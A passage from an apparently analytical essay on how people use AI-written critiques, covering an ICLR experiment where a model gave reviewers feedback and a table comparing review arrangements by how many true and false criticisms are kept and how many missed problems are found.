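| | No feedback | Selected for feedback |
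|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received it |
| Average words added to a review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 807 | 855 |
| Average length of reviewers' responses, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (not a significant difference) |

The feedback clearly led reviewers to revise. If 9.4% of the reviewers who received it would have made changes anyway, the feedback caused about 3,250 of the 5,031 revisions. Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions, or 17.7% of the total.

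Whether the reviews got better is less certain. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But these reviews came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their feedback, and the study did not compare them with reviews that people had revised by themselves. The revised reviews were also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judging reviews were strongly biased by length. Nobody checked whether the criticisms were correct or whether reviewers had missed anything.

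The experiment provides little evidence about recall because the model offered no new problems. It could best have removed false criticisms by pointing out what a reviewer had misread, but it seldom did this. To prevent hallucinations, the researchers required a direct quotation from the paper as proof. Most of the feedback consisted of requests for reviewers to be more specific.

This arrangement keeps the person's search independent, because they finish the draft before the model comments on it. A variant could let the model add its own list of problems at that point. This would combine an independent human search with the model's coverage, but reviewers might copy false criticisms into reviews that had been accurate.

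### What each arrangement should do

The result can even depend on whether the form starts filled in or empty. Suppose a model makes 60 true criticisms and 40 false ones, and an editor judges 70% of each kind correctly, has no opinion about the rest, and leaves those as they are. If the form starts with all 100 filled in, the final critique has 60 true criticisms and 12 false ones. If it starts empty and the editor copies criticisms into it, as in the 2022 experiment, the final critique has 42 true criticisms and no false ones. The editor knows the same things in both cases, but the first result would look like evidence that people are too trusting, and the second like evidence that they throw away good suggestions.

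The table lists the expected effect of each arrangement on a (the share of true criticisms kept), f (the share of false criticisms kept) and s (the share of missed problems found).

| Arrangement | Expected a and f | Expected s | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a pre-filled critique | Both high, because keeping takes no effort | Low | Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any; code reviewers found few of the issues ChatGPT missed |
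| Copy from a list into an empty form | Both lower | Fairly low | More planted flaws found than without help; no comparison with a pre-filled form |
| Check only what the model flags | Depends on skill and time | Zero by design | *Counsel* measures the quality of flags, not recall |
| Edit only the doubtful criticisms | Both higher overall, because confident criticisms pass unchecked | Higher if people use the spare time to search | Worked for verdicts on sentences; untested for critiques |
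| See evidence without the criticism | Both lower | Closer to an unaided search | Avoided over-reliance in verdicts; untested for critiques |
| Write a critique first, then see the model's | Uncertain | Close to an unaided search | Developers proposed it; no counts of bugs |
| Get comments on one's own draft | No new criticisms to keep | Same as an unaided search | More revisions at ICLR; correctness not measured |

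Most of the predictions about s come from reasoning, not experiments. The effect of the pre-filled form on s is the easiest to test because it only requires adding a second group of people. Contractors could review code with planted bugs, with half starting from the critic's list and half seeing it only after submitting their own. Comparing how many of the bugs missed by the critic each group found would show directly how much searching the list had replaced.
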